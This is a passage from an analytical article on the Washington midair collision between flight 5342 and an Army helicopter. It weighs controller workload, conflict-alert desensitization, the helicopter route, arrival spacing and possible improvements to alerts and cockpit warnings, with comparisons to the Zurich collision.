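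The NTSB concluded that the high workload of the combined positions and the lack of a process for assessing risk degraded the tower team's performance and situation awareness. The recordings show how busy the controller was, but not whether he would have issued a safety alert if he had been handling fewer aircraft. He would plausibly have had more time to follow the helicopter and warn the airplane.

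### The evidence for desensitization

Investigators heard the alert tone in 18 of the controller's radio transmissions from the 30 minutes before the accident. One alert could continue through several transmissions, so these were not 18 separate alerts. Display data show five activations in the final 18 minutes. Controllers at the tower said alerts, including nuisance alerts, were common.

These facts show that controllers were frequently exposed to alerts. The controller's behaviour only weakly supports the inference that this exposure made controllers less responsive. He contacted the right helicopter six seconds after the alert began, during busy radio work, which hardly suggests that he ignored it.

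Desensitization might have affected what the controller said, since a controller used to harmless alerts may ask a question when an urgent instruction is needed. But he had already approved visual separation and expected the helicopter to pass behind the jet, so he had another reason to ask whether the helicopter crew could still see the jet. The recordings don't show whether the alert prompted his question or he had noticed the conflict himself.

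The supervisor did not remember the alert activating. He may have learned to disregard the sound, or may have forgotten it after the shock of the accident. The assistant controller, whose duties included pointing out traffic conflicts, remembered the instruction to pass behind the jet, and after it was given began writing notes about the helicopters. Neither account shows that earlier alerts caused the two controllers to miss this one.

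### The helicopter route and the flow of arrivals

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to the approach path for runway 33. It also cites the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, and the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively. The statement includes limitations of the collision warnings in the two aircraft, but does not list the controllers' conflict alert as a cause or contributing factor.

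The tower's dependence on visual separation probably also made its alerts less informative. A former manager said controllers relied on pilots to keep helicopters and airplanes apart "99% of the time". When pilots can see each other, they may safely pass close enough to set off an alert. The alert is the same when a pilot is watching the wrong airplane.

The helicopter's crew also had little reason to expect an airplane from their left. Only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33 in the previous year. Because of poor radio reception, the crew had missed the word "circling" in the first traffic advisory. That word might have told them that the jet would turn toward their route. They were flying above the route's maximum altitude, partly because the Army had not made its pilots aware of possible altimeter errors.

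Poor spacing between arrivals had led the controller to offer runway 33. The tower had asked the approach facility for gaps of 4 miles so that airplanes could take off between landings. Nine of the 16 arrivals from 20:15 until the accident, including flight 5342, were less than 4 miles behind the airplane ahead.

Time-based flow management could have helped. This tool schedules when each aircraft should reach a chosen point, so controllers can merge streams of traffic with less turning and holding. The approach facility had installed it 10 to 12 years earlier and trained its controllers, but had never activated it for the airport. The FAA attributed this to "budget constraints and other program priorities". The tool has been partly in use since October 2025.

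Managers at the approach facility and in the FAA's Washington district expected the tool to make spacing more consistent. Better spacing might have led the controller to leave flight 5342 on its original approach, but this is uncertain because the tool could not have removed the demand. The airport was accepting up to 36 arrivals an hour, and the approach facility had asked in 2023 to reduce that to 32. A tower manager said that district managers had called the request "too political". The FAA lowered the rate to 30 after the accident.

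### What better alerts could have changed

The visual alert in Zurich needed no new technology, because a simple projection could detect that the two aircraft were at the same level on crossing paths. Keeping the alert available would probably have given the controller enough time to issue a normal instruction. If the maintenance made that impossible, the provider could have kept a second controller at the screens.

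In Washington, a clearer alert could have gained the controller only a few seconds. He began telling the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet nine seconds after the alert started. If an alert graded by severity, as the NTSB has since recommended, had cut that delay to three seconds, he would have spoken 23 seconds before the collision instead of 17. Those six seconds could have mattered, but the crew would still have needed to hear the instruction and know which airplane to pass behind.

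A severity cue might have helped more by prompting the controller to order a turn, which a crew can carry out correctly even while watching the wrong airplane. He could also have told flight 5342 to climb, which would not have depended on the helicopter's radio. These benefits are plausible, but they assume that the controller would have acted on the cue despite the instructor pilot's assurance that he had the traffic in sight.

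Thirty seconds before the collision, the jet was turning onto its final approach to runway 33, and the alert began 4 seconds later. A program that predicted the turn, using either a rule based on the assigned runway or a machine-learning model trained on past approaches, might have detected the conflict before the turn and issued an alert earlier. It would probably also flag many helicopters whose crews intended to pass safely behind the airplane, unless it could reliably predict which ones would do so.

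Better cockpit equipment could have warned the crews directly. The airplane was too low for its TCAS to give instructions to climb or descend. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give these instructions at lower altitudes reduced the collision risk by more than 90 percent. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low and could not hear the alerts through their helmets.

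In March 2025, the FAA removed the section of the helicopter route near the runway 33 approach from its charts. This offered more certain protection than an alert or a pilot's eyesight, which controllers no longer have to rely on to separate airplanes from helicopters there.

Extra staff would have helped only if someone had the task and the time to watch for conflicts. In Zurich, a second controller at the screens could have followed the Boeing and the Tupolev while his colleague handled the Airbus. In Washington, two other people in the tower could have intervened, but the supervisor was overseeing the whole operation and the assistant was also keeping notes. A separate helicopter controller would have been directly responsible for the helicopter and could have warned it by radio.
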